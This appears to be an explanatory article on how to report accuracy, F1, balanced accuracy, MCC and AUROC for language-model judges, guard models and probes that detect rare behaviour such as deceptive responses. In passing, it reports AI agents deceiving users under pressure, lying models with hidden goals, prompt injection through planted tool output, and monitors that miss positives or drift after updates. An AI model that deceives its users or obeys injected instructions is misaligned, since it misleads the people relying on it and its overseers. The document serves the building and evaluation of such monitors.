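# Reporting results for language-model classifiers tested on few examples: accuracy, F1, AUC and undefined values

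## Test sets, confusion matrices and the scores computed from them

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and not spam, or ill and healthy. Many newer classifiers are language models, or small add-ons to them, and developers use them to mark answers right or wrong, to stop harmful requests, and to catch another model misreporting what it has done. To evaluate a classifier, its builders run it on a test set, a collection of cases whose true class they know, and count the mistakes. They then summarize the counts in one or two published scores, such as accuracy, F1 or the area under a curve (AUC).

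Statisticians and medical researchers have long disagreed about which score to report. The choice matters especially here because the behavior being detected is often rare. A test set may contain hundreds of honest responses and only a handful of deceptive ones. With so few deceptive examples, some common scores are unstable and a few can be undefined.

### Judges, guard models and probes

Most language-model classifiers are LLM judges, guard models or activation probes. Reporting depends on whether a classifier gives only a label ("deceptive", "unsafe") or also a score, a number for how strongly the case leans towards that label. A probe always gives a score. A judge or guard model prints a label, and whether users can also get a score depends on the prompt and on how much of the model's output the provider exposes.

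An LLM judge is a language model prompted to label another model's output. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) treat the judge as a binary classifier that reads a question and a response and returns 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". They measure its errors against human labels. These errors distort any measurement that relies on the judge. If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, a model that is right 50% of the time will appear to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 84% of the time.

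There are two ways to get a finer score than 0 or 1 from a judge. The first is to prompt for one. *UQLM* (2025), a Python package for estimating the uncertainty of language-model answers, includes judge prompts for four kinds of answer: a yes/no verdict, a three-way verdict, a five-point rating or any number between 0 and 1. The second is to compute a score from the judge's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it might write next. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) add up the probability of the tokens that spell "YES" and divide by the total for "YES" and "NO" together. The printed verdict reduces that fraction to a yes or no. Their method works only where the provider returns token probabilities, and some providers do not.

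Token probabilities contain information that is missing from the printed label. In tests of *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for pooling the scores of LLM judges, the mean rank correlation was 0.263 with printed scores alone and 0.367 when probability-based scores were added. The paper recommends that any benchmark report state the score range, how the scores were extracted, and whether they came from token probabilities or printed labels.

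Guard models are language models with extra training in content moderation. They read a user's prompt or a model's response and decide whether it is safe. *Llama Guard* (2023), built on Meta's Llama 2, must print "safe" or "unsafe" on its first line and, if unsafe, list the violated categories on the second. Its score is the probability of that first token. *TWGuard* (2026), a guard model adapted to a local linguistic context, uses the same score because guard models of this kind provide no other. The choice of metric can depend on whether a classifier returns a score. Meta's researchers wanted to compare Llama Guard with rival systems by average precision, which needs a score for every case. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure content filter returned no probability, so the researchers used precision, recall and F1 for those comparisons.

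*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation probe as a small model, often just a logistic regression, trained on the internal activations of the language model being monitored. That model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes in the study beat several language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A probe outputs a number, so someone has to choose a threshold above which the system treats a case as positive. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. The prompted Gemini models in the same study needed no threshold because they returned a decision directly.

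### One hundred responses, eight of them deceptive

Suppose a language model has produced 100 responses, and careful reviewers have found 8 of them deceptive and 92 honest. The positive class is the one the classifier should detect, here "deceptive". Prevalence is the share of cases in the positive class, here 0.08. A classifier gives each response a score and flags every response that scores above its threshold. It flags 7 responses, of which 5 are deceptive and 2 are honest, and misses the other 3 deceptive responses.

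A confusion matrix is the table of these four counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 5 true positives (TP) | 3 false negatives (FN) | 8 |
| Honest | 2 false positives (FP) | 90 true negatives (TN) | 92 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The common metrics are all ratios of these counts, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

| Metric | Formula | Here | Value |
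|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 95/100 | 0.95 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 5/8 | 0.625 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/92 | 0.022 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 5/7 | 0.714 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 10/15 | 0.667 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity and others call the true-positive rate, is the share of deceptive responses that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that it flags. Specificity, here 0.978, is one minus that rate. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are deceptive.

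F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the example, precision and recall are close together, so the choice of mean hardly matters. But a classifier that flagged a single response, correctly, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.125. The ordinary average of those is 0.56, which is too high for a classifier that missed 7 of the 8 responses it should have flagged, while the F1 is 0.22.

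The 0.95 accuracy is only slightly higher than the 0.92 that a classifier would score on the same responses by never flagging anything. F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the true negatives, but its value depends on which class is called positive. If "honest" were the positive class, the same table would give an F1 of 0.973 instead of 0.667. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show a similar change in one table, from 0.727 to 0.984, and conclude that every F1 value needs its positive class stated beside it. Balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity) and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells, keep the same value when the classes are swapped.

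Everything in the second table also depends on the threshold. Baygin and colleagues applied several thresholds to the same set of scores for 2,000 constructed cases, a tenth of them positive. Raising the threshold from 0.280 to 0.568 lowered recall from 0.950 to 0.780 and raised precision from 0.353 to 0.700.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank the cases, without requiring a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made of one deceptive and one honest response, in which the deceptive response has the higher score. In the example, the 8 deceptive and 92 honest responses form 736 pairs. The scores order 662 of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.90.

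That figure cannot be computed from the confusion matrix alone. The matrix shows that 450 of the pairs are ordered correctly (5 caught deceptive responses, each paired with 90 unflagged honest ones) and 6 are ordered wrongly (3 missed deceptive responses, each paired with 2 false alarms). In the other 280 pairs, both responses fall on the same side of the threshold, so only the scores can separate them. Here, 212 of the 280 are in the right order. If the judge printed only yes or no, all 280 would be ties. This is why Gulati and Wunder, who have the probabilities, do not use the printed verdict as their main point of comparison.

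### Small means few positives

Although the test set has 100 responses, recall is computed from only the 8 deceptive ones, so it changes in steps of 1/8. The classifier caught 5 of the 8, for a recall of 0.625. One more would have made it 0.75, and one fewer 0.5. Adding 10,000 honest responses would make the estimate of the false-positive rate very precise but would not make the estimate of recall any more precise.

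Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, illustrates this with a larger test set. Of 2,000 texts, 300 are positive, so the sample size for recall is 300. With an observed recall of 0.88, a standard 95% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples) runs from 0.838 to 0.912. With 30 positives and the same recall, it runs from 0.719 to 0.955. The first classifier is clearly good, but the second might be missing more than a quarter of the positive texts.

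Test sets in this field often contain few positive cases. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested nine language models on 477 simulated office and shopping tasks under pressure, and had an LLM judge decide whether each model's report to its user was deceptive. The judge reached a firm verdict on more than 400 runs for every model. Among those, it found 7 deceptive runs for GPT-6 Astra, 10 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and none for Claude Opus 5. Anyone testing a deception detector on GPT-6 Astra's runs alone would have 405 cases and would compute recall from only 7 of them. On Claude Opus 5's runs, recall would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

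For their own test of an activation probe, Zhang and colleagues used runs from Gemini models, which deceive more often. The test set had 37 positives for outright false claims and 295 negatives. The probe's recall was 0.189 at a strict threshold, 0.568 at a looser one and 1.000 at the loosest. These figures correspond to 7, 21 and 37 runs, so each run changes recall by 2.7 percentage points. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also supplied the "true" labels, so strictly the probe's recall measures how often it agrees with that model.

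The size of a test set also depends on what counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to hijack an AI agent. The agent attempted each scenario ten times, and the test produced 602 scored rows from only 82 distinct scenarios. The agent carried out the planted instruction at least once in just 38 of those scenarios. This was below the minimum of 40 positive cases that Gao had set before running the test, so Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient". That rule is stricter than the ones most papers use. Counting scenarios instead of rows also avoids overstating the size of the test, since ten attempts at one scenario are much less informative than attempts at ten scenarios.

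### The denominator of precision

Recall divides by the number of deceptive responses. Once the reviewers have finished, this number is 8 for every classifier tested on the set. Precision divides by the number of responses the classifier flags, which depends on the classifier and is known only after it has run.

In the example, the denominator of precision is 7. If one more honest response had scored just above the threshold, precision would be 5/8, or 0.625. If one of the caught responses had scored just below it, the numerator and denominator would both change, and precision would be 4/6, or 0.667. A stricter classifier might flag only 3 responses, all of them deceptive, and have a precision of 1.0 based on 3 cases. If a classifier flagged nothing, its precision would be undefined.

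This makes it hard to compare two published precisions, even from the same test set, because 0.71 on 7 flags is much weaker evidence than 0.71 on 70. It also complicates the error bars. Baygin and colleagues note that the usual intervals for a proportion assume independent cases and a fixed denominator. Recall on a given test set has a fixed denominator, but precision does not unless we treat the number of flags as given.

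F1 has part of the same problem. Its denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of examples flagged plus the number truly positive, here 7 + 8 = 15. The number truly positive is fixed by the test set, but the number flagged depends on the classifier. Anglin points out that F1 is not a simple proportion and that the textbook confidence interval formulas do not apply to it. Without the counts, a reader cannot tell whether an F1 of 0.667 came from a denominator of 15 or 1,500.

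### What goes in the headline

Researchers disagree about which result to report first. For the same classifier on the same 100 responses, one paper could lead with an F1 of 0.667, another with an AUROC of 0.90, and another with a recall of 0.625 at a false-positive rate of about 2%.

Some researchers report one score at a threshold because a deployed system has a threshold and its decisions affect users. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, describes F1 as "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness" and ranks guard models by it. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) make a similar but more careful argument in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. They argue that if a model's users see only a yes or no, metrics for yes/no decisions should take precedence over ranking metrics, and researchers should fix the threshold in advance.

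Others prefer a ranking score because the right threshold is often unknown when the paper is written and will differ between users. For this reason, TWGuard uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. The choice of score can change which model ranks first. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on six mixed datasets and reported both AUPRC and F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their own LLaDA-Guard had a higher average F1 than Qwen3Guard 8B (84.9 against 82.8, on a scale of 100) but a lower average AUPRC (92.7 against 94.1).

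Another group, mostly people who build monitors, reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Every false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or blocks an innocent user, so they set a limit on false alarms and measure how much the detector catches within it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports results for three detectors, one of them an activation probe, on lies told by eight models with hidden goals. Their median AUROCs were 0.94, 0.91 and 0.91, but with the false-positive rate held to 2%, they caught 43%, 40% and 39% of the lies. In Gao's case, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%.

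A classifier's false positive rate can also rise sharply after launch while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze it, and then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

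## The case for one score at a threshold: accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation

When users see only a classifier's decisions, it makes sense to score the confusion matrix directly. Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) each reduce the matrix's four counts to one number in a different way.

The table gives all four scores for the example classifier, tested on 8 deceptive and 92 honest responses. It also gives them for two rules whose output doesn't depend on the response, and for two variants of the classifier that each differ from it on one response.

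| | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0.920 | 0 | 0.500 | undefined |
| Flag everything | 0.080 | 0.148 | 0.500 | undefined |
| Example classifier | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.802 | 0.641 |
| One more deceptive response caught | 0.960 | 0.750 | 0.864 | 0.728 |
| One more honest response flagged | 0.940 | 0.625 | 0.796 | 0.592 |

MCC has no value for the first two rules because its formula divides zero by zero, though the Python library scikit-learn prints 0.

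### Accuracy

Accuracy is the easiest of the four to do statistics with. It is a proportion, so accuracy on a random sample of the cases a classifier will be used on is an unbiased estimate of the share it will get right. Each case counts once and the denominator does not depend on the classifier, so the standard interval formulas apply. For 95 right out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval (a common choice for proportions) runs from 0.888 to 0.978.

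Accuracy is also the natural choice when the two classes are interchangeable. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *LxCIM*, show that any score that depends only on the total numbers of right and wrong decisions, whichever class they fall in, carries the same information as accuracy. Their example is causal discovery, where a program decides which of two variables causes the other. The order of the variables doesn't matter, so either answer could be the positive class. Much the same is true of a judge that picks the better of two answers. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against accuracy for most judges but accept it for these pairwise comparisons, because the two labels come out balanced.

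Accuracy depends heavily on how common honest and deceptive responses are. It equals prevalence times recall plus (1 − prevalence) times specificity, which in the example is 0.08 × 0.625 + 0.92 × 0.978. Recall gets 8% of the weight, so the classifier could miss every deceptive response and lose only five percentage points of accuracy.

Baygin and colleagues constructed a more extreme example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990, compared with 0.949 for a screening model that catches 80 of the 100 positives and raises 495 false alarms. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with 0.500 for the rule and 0.875 for the model.

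This is known as the accuracy paradox, but the arithmetic is sound, since the rule makes 100 mistakes and the screening model makes 515. The rule would be the better choice if a missed positive were no worse than a false alarm. Few people who build a detector for a rare behavior believe that, so their real objection is that accuracy counts both errors equally. The simplest remedy is to report the accuracy of the better constant rule alongside the model's. An accuracy of 0.95 next to a baseline of 0.92 is unlikely to mislead anyone. The gap of 0.03 is 5 positives caught minus 2 false alarms, out of 100 responses.

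### F1

F1 makes most sense where the negatives are numerous and uninteresting. Document search is the classic use. A search engine that returns ten pages has also correctly left out billions of others. Counting them would give every search engine an accuracy of almost 1, so F1 leaves them out. According to Chicco and Jurman (2020), *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Dice and Sørensen each devised the formula for ecology in 1948, and van Rijsbergen rediscovered it in the 1970s.

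Detecting rare deception is a similar problem. Catching one more deceptive response raises the example classifier's F1 from 0.667 to 0.75, but its accuracy only from 0.95 to 0.96. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that F1 also doesn't reward improving precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse.

That protection weakens when positives are common. A rule that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). With 8 deceptive responses in 100, this is 0.148. With equal numbers of each class, it is 0.667, the same as the example classifier's score. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the formula for F1 and its weighted variants, and regards any classifier that scores below this baseline as ineffective.

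Another scenario from Baygin and colleagues shows the drawback of leaving true negatives out of F1. They fixed the true positives at 90 and the false negatives and false positives at 10 each, then increased the number of true negatives. The last column below adds the F1 of a rule that flags everything.

| True negatives | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.900 | −0.100 | 0.952 |
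| 10 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.809 | 0.645 |
| 1,000 | 0.982 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.165 |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.020 |

F1 is 0.900 in every row because the counts in its formula don't change. In the top row, the test set has only 10 negatives and the classifier flags all of them. In the bottom row, it flags only 10 of 10,010 negatives, which is an excellent result. An F1 of 0.900 alone doesn't distinguish these classifiers, but readers can tell them apart from the baseline F1, which is 0.952 in the top row and 0.020 in the bottom row.

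Whether the constant F1 is a fault depends on who is using it. It suits a reviewer who reads the 100 flagged cases, because that reviewer finds 90 real ones in every row and never sees the true negatives.

Ferrer objects that if two classifiers make the same number of mistakes on a test set, the one that flags more examples gets the higher F1. This is because 1 − F1 equals the number of mistakes divided by the sum of the number of positives and the number of flags. A classifier that makes five mistakes on the example test set has an accuracy of 0.95 whether they are misses or false alarms. Its F1 is 0.545 if all five are misses, 0.667 if three are misses and two are false alarms, and 0.762 if all five are false alarms.

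Ferrer calls it odd to reward flagging for its own sake. A defender of F1 could answer that the extra flags let a classifier miss nothing, and that for a detector a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. It is harder to answer the objection that the relative weight F1 gives the two mistakes is hidden and changes from one classifier to the next. Catching one more positive raises F1 by (2 − F1)/F1 times as much as one more false alarm lowers it. That ratio is 2 for the example classifier, about 1.2 for a classifier with an F1 of 0.9, and 9 for one with an F1 of 0.2.

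F1's dependence on which class is treated as positive is easier to fix, since naming the class is enough. Reporting precision and recall beside F1 solves most of the other problems, because a reader who also knows the number of positives can then work out the catches, misses and false alarms. In the example, a recall of 0.625 on 8 positives means 5 catches and 3 misses, and a precision of 0.714 then means 2 false alarms.

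### Averaging F1 over both classes

Some researchers avoid choosing a positive class by averaging the F1 scores of the two classes, which gives macro-F1. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, show how little one can learn from macro-F1 on a small test set. They trained models on de-identified transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline to classify whether a caller was at risk (had a wish to be dead or non-specific suicidal thoughts) and whether the risk was high (the thoughts involved a method, an intent or a plan). The at-risk test set had 75 calls, 52% of them positive, and the high-risk test set had 60 calls, 30% of them positive.

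After a short training run, the smallest language model labelled every call "no" on the high-risk question. It missed all 18 high-risk callers, yet it had an accuracy of 70% and a macro-F1 of 41.2 on a scale of 100. On the at-risk question, three encoder models (networks that classify text without generating any) labelled all or nearly all of the calls "yes", with macro-F1 scores from 33.6 to 37.2. A helpline could not use either kind of model, because the first would never send an alert and the others would send one for almost every call.

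The class sizes alone explain these scores. A model that always gives the same answer has an F1 of zero for the class it never names, so its macro-F1 is half its F1 for the other class. This equals q/(1 + q), where q is the share of cases in the class it always names. Always answering "no" when 70% of calls are negative gives 0.412, and always answering "yes" when 52% are positive gives 0.342. The two failures happened on different questions, but their scores would also have been close on the same question, since always answering "no" on the at-risk calls would have scored 0.324. The score for flagging nothing also rises as positives become rarer, and is 0.479 on the example set of 100 responses.

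Ma and colleagues recommend reporting recall on the positive class and the area under the precision-recall curve alongside macro-F1. Recall is zero for a model that flagged nobody, but it can be 100% for a model that flagged too many callers. Reporting the four counts, as Ma and colleagues do for their main models, reveals both failures. They also counted any output they could not parse as a "no", so a model that printed only nonsense would have the same counts as one that judged every caller to be safe.

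Small differences in macro-F1 mean little with a test set this small, even for the better models. Ma and colleagues estimate that changing the result for one call moves macro-F1 by one to two points, and they do not compare the models statistically.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity, is what accuracy would be if each class made up half of the test set. In the example it is (0.625 + 0.978)/2, or 0.802. Any rule that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 at any prevalence, so readers do not need to work out a baseline.

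Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue for balanced accuracy as the way to choose an LLM judge. They have a particular job in mind for the judge, which is to measure how often different models misbehave so that people can compare the models. If a model's true violation rate is x, the judge will on average report a rate of

recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x).

The difference between two models' reported rates is the true difference multiplied by (recall − false-positive rate). That multiplier is Youden's J, a diagnostic-testing statistic from 1950. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so J and balanced accuracy always rank judges in the same order. The example classifier has a J of 0.603 and would shrink a true 10-point difference in deception rates to about 6 points. The judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones has a J of 0.6, so it shrank a 40-point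 gap between two models to 24 points.

Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice of score with two judges tested on 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and F1 (0.47 against 0.45), but A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues conclude that choosing by accuracy or F1 would select the wrong judge.

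They also ran 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models to rank. Choosing the judge by balanced accuracy found the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. However, they drew each judge's recall and false-positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. The simulation supports using balanced accuracy to weed out bad judges, but it is weaker evidence for using it to choose between two good ones.

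The main weakness of balanced accuracy is the weight it gives to a miss. Ferrer shows that it weights each mistake in inverse proportion to the size of the example's true class. With 8 deceptive and 92 honest responses, one miss counts as much as 11.5 false alarms. In Baygin and colleagues' scenario with 1% prevalence, one miss counts as much as 99, which is how their screening model could have a balanced accuracy of 0.875 when only 14% of its flags were correct. This weighting might suit a given application, but it depends on the class proportions in the test set rather than on a judgment about the harm.

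A second classifier might catch 6 of the 8 deceptive responses in the example but also flag 13 honest ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.804, slightly higher than the original's 0.802, but its precision would be 0.316 instead of 0.714. A reviewer would have to read 19 responses to find 6 deceptive ones, compared with 7 responses to find 5 using the original. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that the judge with the higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and advise also looking at the confusion matrix and the error rate for each class.

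Balanced accuracy is also sensitive to each positive when there are few of them. In the example, half of the score depends on the 8 positive responses. Catching one more of them raises the score by 0.0625, while one more false alarm lowers it by 0.005.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC treats the true labels and the classifier's flags as two columns of ones and zeros and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them. In terms of the four counts, it is

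MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1, when every decision is wrong, to 1, when every decision is right, and random guessing scores about 0. For the example classifier, MCC is (450 − 6)/692, or 0.641. Because the formula uses all four counts, MCC can distinguish between classifiers with the same F1. Berrar (2024), in *Performance Measures for Binary Classification*, gives an example of ten cases with 3 true positives, 2 false negatives, 1 false positive and 4 true negatives. The F1 is 0.667, the same as for the example classifier, but the MCC is only 0.408. Berrar's classifier wrongly flags one in five negatives, while the example classifier wrongly flags one in 46.

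Chicco and Jurman want the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to replace accuracy and F1 as the standard score for yes/no classification. They argue that MCC is high only when a classifier does well on both classes, however many examples each class has. In their main example, 91 of 100 patients are sick. The classifier correctly identifies 90 of them but calls all 9 healthy patients sick. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, but MCC is −0.03. In another example, with 50 sick and 50 healthy patients, the classifier identifies 47 of the sick patients but only 5 of the healthy ones. Its F1 is 0.66 and its MCC is 0.07.

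These examples count against reporting F1 alone, but much less against reporting it beside the baseline of calling everyone sick. That baseline would have an F1 of 0.953 in the first example and 0.667 in the second, and the classifier scores lower in both. In Chicco and Jurman's two examples with rare positives, F1 and MCC are similar. When the classifier finds 2 of the 11 sick patients among 100, F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31.

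Chicco and Jurman also tested five kinds of classifier on gene data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. A nearest-neighbor method ranked first on F1 and accuracy, with a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.52. Gradient boosting ranked first on MCC, with a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.69. The choice of score can therefore change which method ranks first. The example is weak evidence about which method is better, because each test set had only about 12 people, even though they averaged over ten runs.

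The European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics repeats this argument in its practice recommendations, *ESR Essentials*, and describes MCC as "more informative and truthful" than accuracy or even F1.

Ferrer disagrees, and rewrites MCC as Youden's J multiplied by √[π(1 − π) / f(1 − f)], where π is the prevalence and f is the share of cases that the classifier flags. On a given test set, π is the same for every classifier but f can vary, so among classifiers with the same positive J, MCC is higher for those that flag very few or very many cases. In Ferrer's example, there are 500 positives and 500 negatives. A classifier with 125 misses and 125 false alarms has an MCC of 0.50. A classifier with 250 misses and no false alarms has an MCC of 0.58, and so does one with 250 false alarms and no misses. All three have a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Ferrer sees no reason to prefer lopsided decisions,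 and would rather set an explicit weight for each kind of mistake.

The preference makes sense for at least one use, comparing models' violation rates, which is the use Collot and colleagues have in mind. The sampling noise in a judge's estimate of a model's violation rate is proportional to √[f(1 − f)], the same term that appears in Ferrer's formula, so it is greatest when the judge flags about half of the responses. For two models with violation rates close to the prevalence in the test set, MCC therefore measures how large the reported difference is compared with the noise. Judge A reports larger but noisier differences between models than judge B does. Their MCCs are nearly equal, at 0.427 for A and 0.423 for B, so they would be about equally good at telling two similar models apart. Collot and colleagues did not include MCC in their simulation.

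### Wrong labels and rare positives

All of these arguments assume that the reference labels in the test set are correct. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated what happens when they are not. One simulation has 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a classifier whose true recall and specificity are both 0.8. The reference labels are wrong for 10% of the cases in each class. Foody's counts give the following scores.

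| | Perfect labels | 10% wrong, errors unrelated to the classifier's | 10% wrong, errors shared with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| MCC | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

In a more extreme simulation, where 30% of the labels were wrong and the classifier shared the errors, a classifier no better than a coin toss had an apparent MCC of up to 0.65. The claim that a high MCC guarantees good performance on both classes can therefore fail when the labels are imperfect. The table shows that label errors distort the other scores too, so Foody's result is a reason to check the labels rather than to prefer another score. Checking matters especially when one language model supplies the labels and a similar model is the classifier, since the two may well make the same mistakes.

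The choice between F1 and MCC matters less for detectors of rare behavior than the intensity of the dispute suggests. In Chicco and Jurman's formula, MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall (the square root of their product) as the number of true negatives grows. F1 is the harmonic mean of the same two numbers. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.668, the MCC is 0.641 and the F1 is 0.667.

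F1 and MCC differ when precision and recall are far apart. The classifier that flagged only one response, correctly, missed almost everything, and its F1 of 0.22 is lower than its MCC of 0.34. The two scores can also differ widely when positives are common, as in a test of a judge that marks answers "correct" when most answers are correct. An F1 reported without a baseline is most likely to mislead in that case.

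*Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) compared F1 and MCC over many pairs of classifiers that predict which program modules contain faults. The two scores were more likely to rank a pair differently when the difference in F1 was small, and the median difference was only 0.066. On the example test set, catching one more positive raises F1 by 0.083. With so few positives, a single response could account for a typical gap between two classifiers, and if F1 and MCC then ranked them differently, that would reveal little about either score.

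Chicco and Jurman (2020) recommended MCC for classifiers with a fixed threshold and areas under curves for those without one. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) also proposes MCC as the standard in place of the AUROC. This is harder to justify, because the AUROC does not require a chosen threshold.

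## The case for the area under the curve

Accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and MCC all depend on a chosen threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, and researchers use it almost as often as accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviewed the metrics in papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at ICML (general machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability), with AUROC second at both. AUROC was the most common at CHIL (machine learning for health).

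### From a ranked list to a curve

To draw the ROC curve, we first rank the 100 example responses from highest to lowest score. The 7 flagged responses in the confusion matrix (5 deceptive, 2 honest) must fill the first seven places. The table gives one possible ranking of the 8 deceptive responses that fits both the matrix and the AUROC of 0.90. For each one, the last two columns give the false-positive rate and precision of a classifier that flags that response and everything ranked above it.

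| Deceptive response | Place in the list | Honest responses above it | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.022 | 0.714 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 0.065 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 25 | 18 | 0.196 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 55 | 47 | 0.511 | 0.145 |

The curve starts with a threshold above every score, where the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one response at a time, each deceptive response raises recall by 1/8 and each honest one raises the false-positive rate by 1/92. Plotting recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis gives a staircase from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The first three steps go up, the fourth goes right, and the classifier's actual threshold corresponds to the point with a recall of 0.625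 and a false-positive rate of 0.022.

Each upward step in the curve corresponds to one deceptive response. A strip of height 1/8 runs from that step to the right-hand edge of the plot, and its width is the share of honest responses ranked below that deceptive response. The width is 1 for the top three responses and 45/92 for the one ranked 55th. The eight strips have a total area of 0.899.

Each strip counts the honest responses that score below one deceptive response, so the area is also the share of deceptive-honest pairs that are ordered correctly, 662 out of 736. If the two responses in a pair have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve runs diagonally, so the pair counts as half. A test set with no positives has no pairs, and its AUROC is therefore undefined.

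With 8 positives, moving one of them in the ranking can change the AUROC by up to 1/8, or 0.125. If the other 99 responses kept their order, moving the deceptive response in place 55 to the bottom of the list would lower the AUROC to 0.838, and moving it to the top would raise it to 0.963. Moving one honest response can change the AUROC by at most 1/92, or 0.011.

### What stays the same

The best argument for AUROC is that the person who builds a classifier often doesn't know how it will be used. A developer may publish a probe before any user has decided how many false alarms to accept. AUROC lets those users compare probes without guessing at a threshold.

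AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, as Brogueira and Figueiredo point out, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. A researcher can therefore compare a probe that outputs any real number with a judge whose score is a token probability between 0 and 1. However, AUROC does not measure whether the scores are good probabilities. Baygin and colleagues rescaled one set of 5,000 predictions in three ways, one overconfident and one underconfident, and all three had an AUROC of 0.825.

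Changing the prevalence alone doesn't change the AUROC either. In another of Baygin and colleagues' scenarios, 100 positives and 100 negatives have randomly drawn scores, with the positives higher on average. Using 99 copies of each negative score gives 10,000 cases, 1% of them positive. Every positive still outranks the same share of negatives, so the AUROC is 0.866 in both sets.

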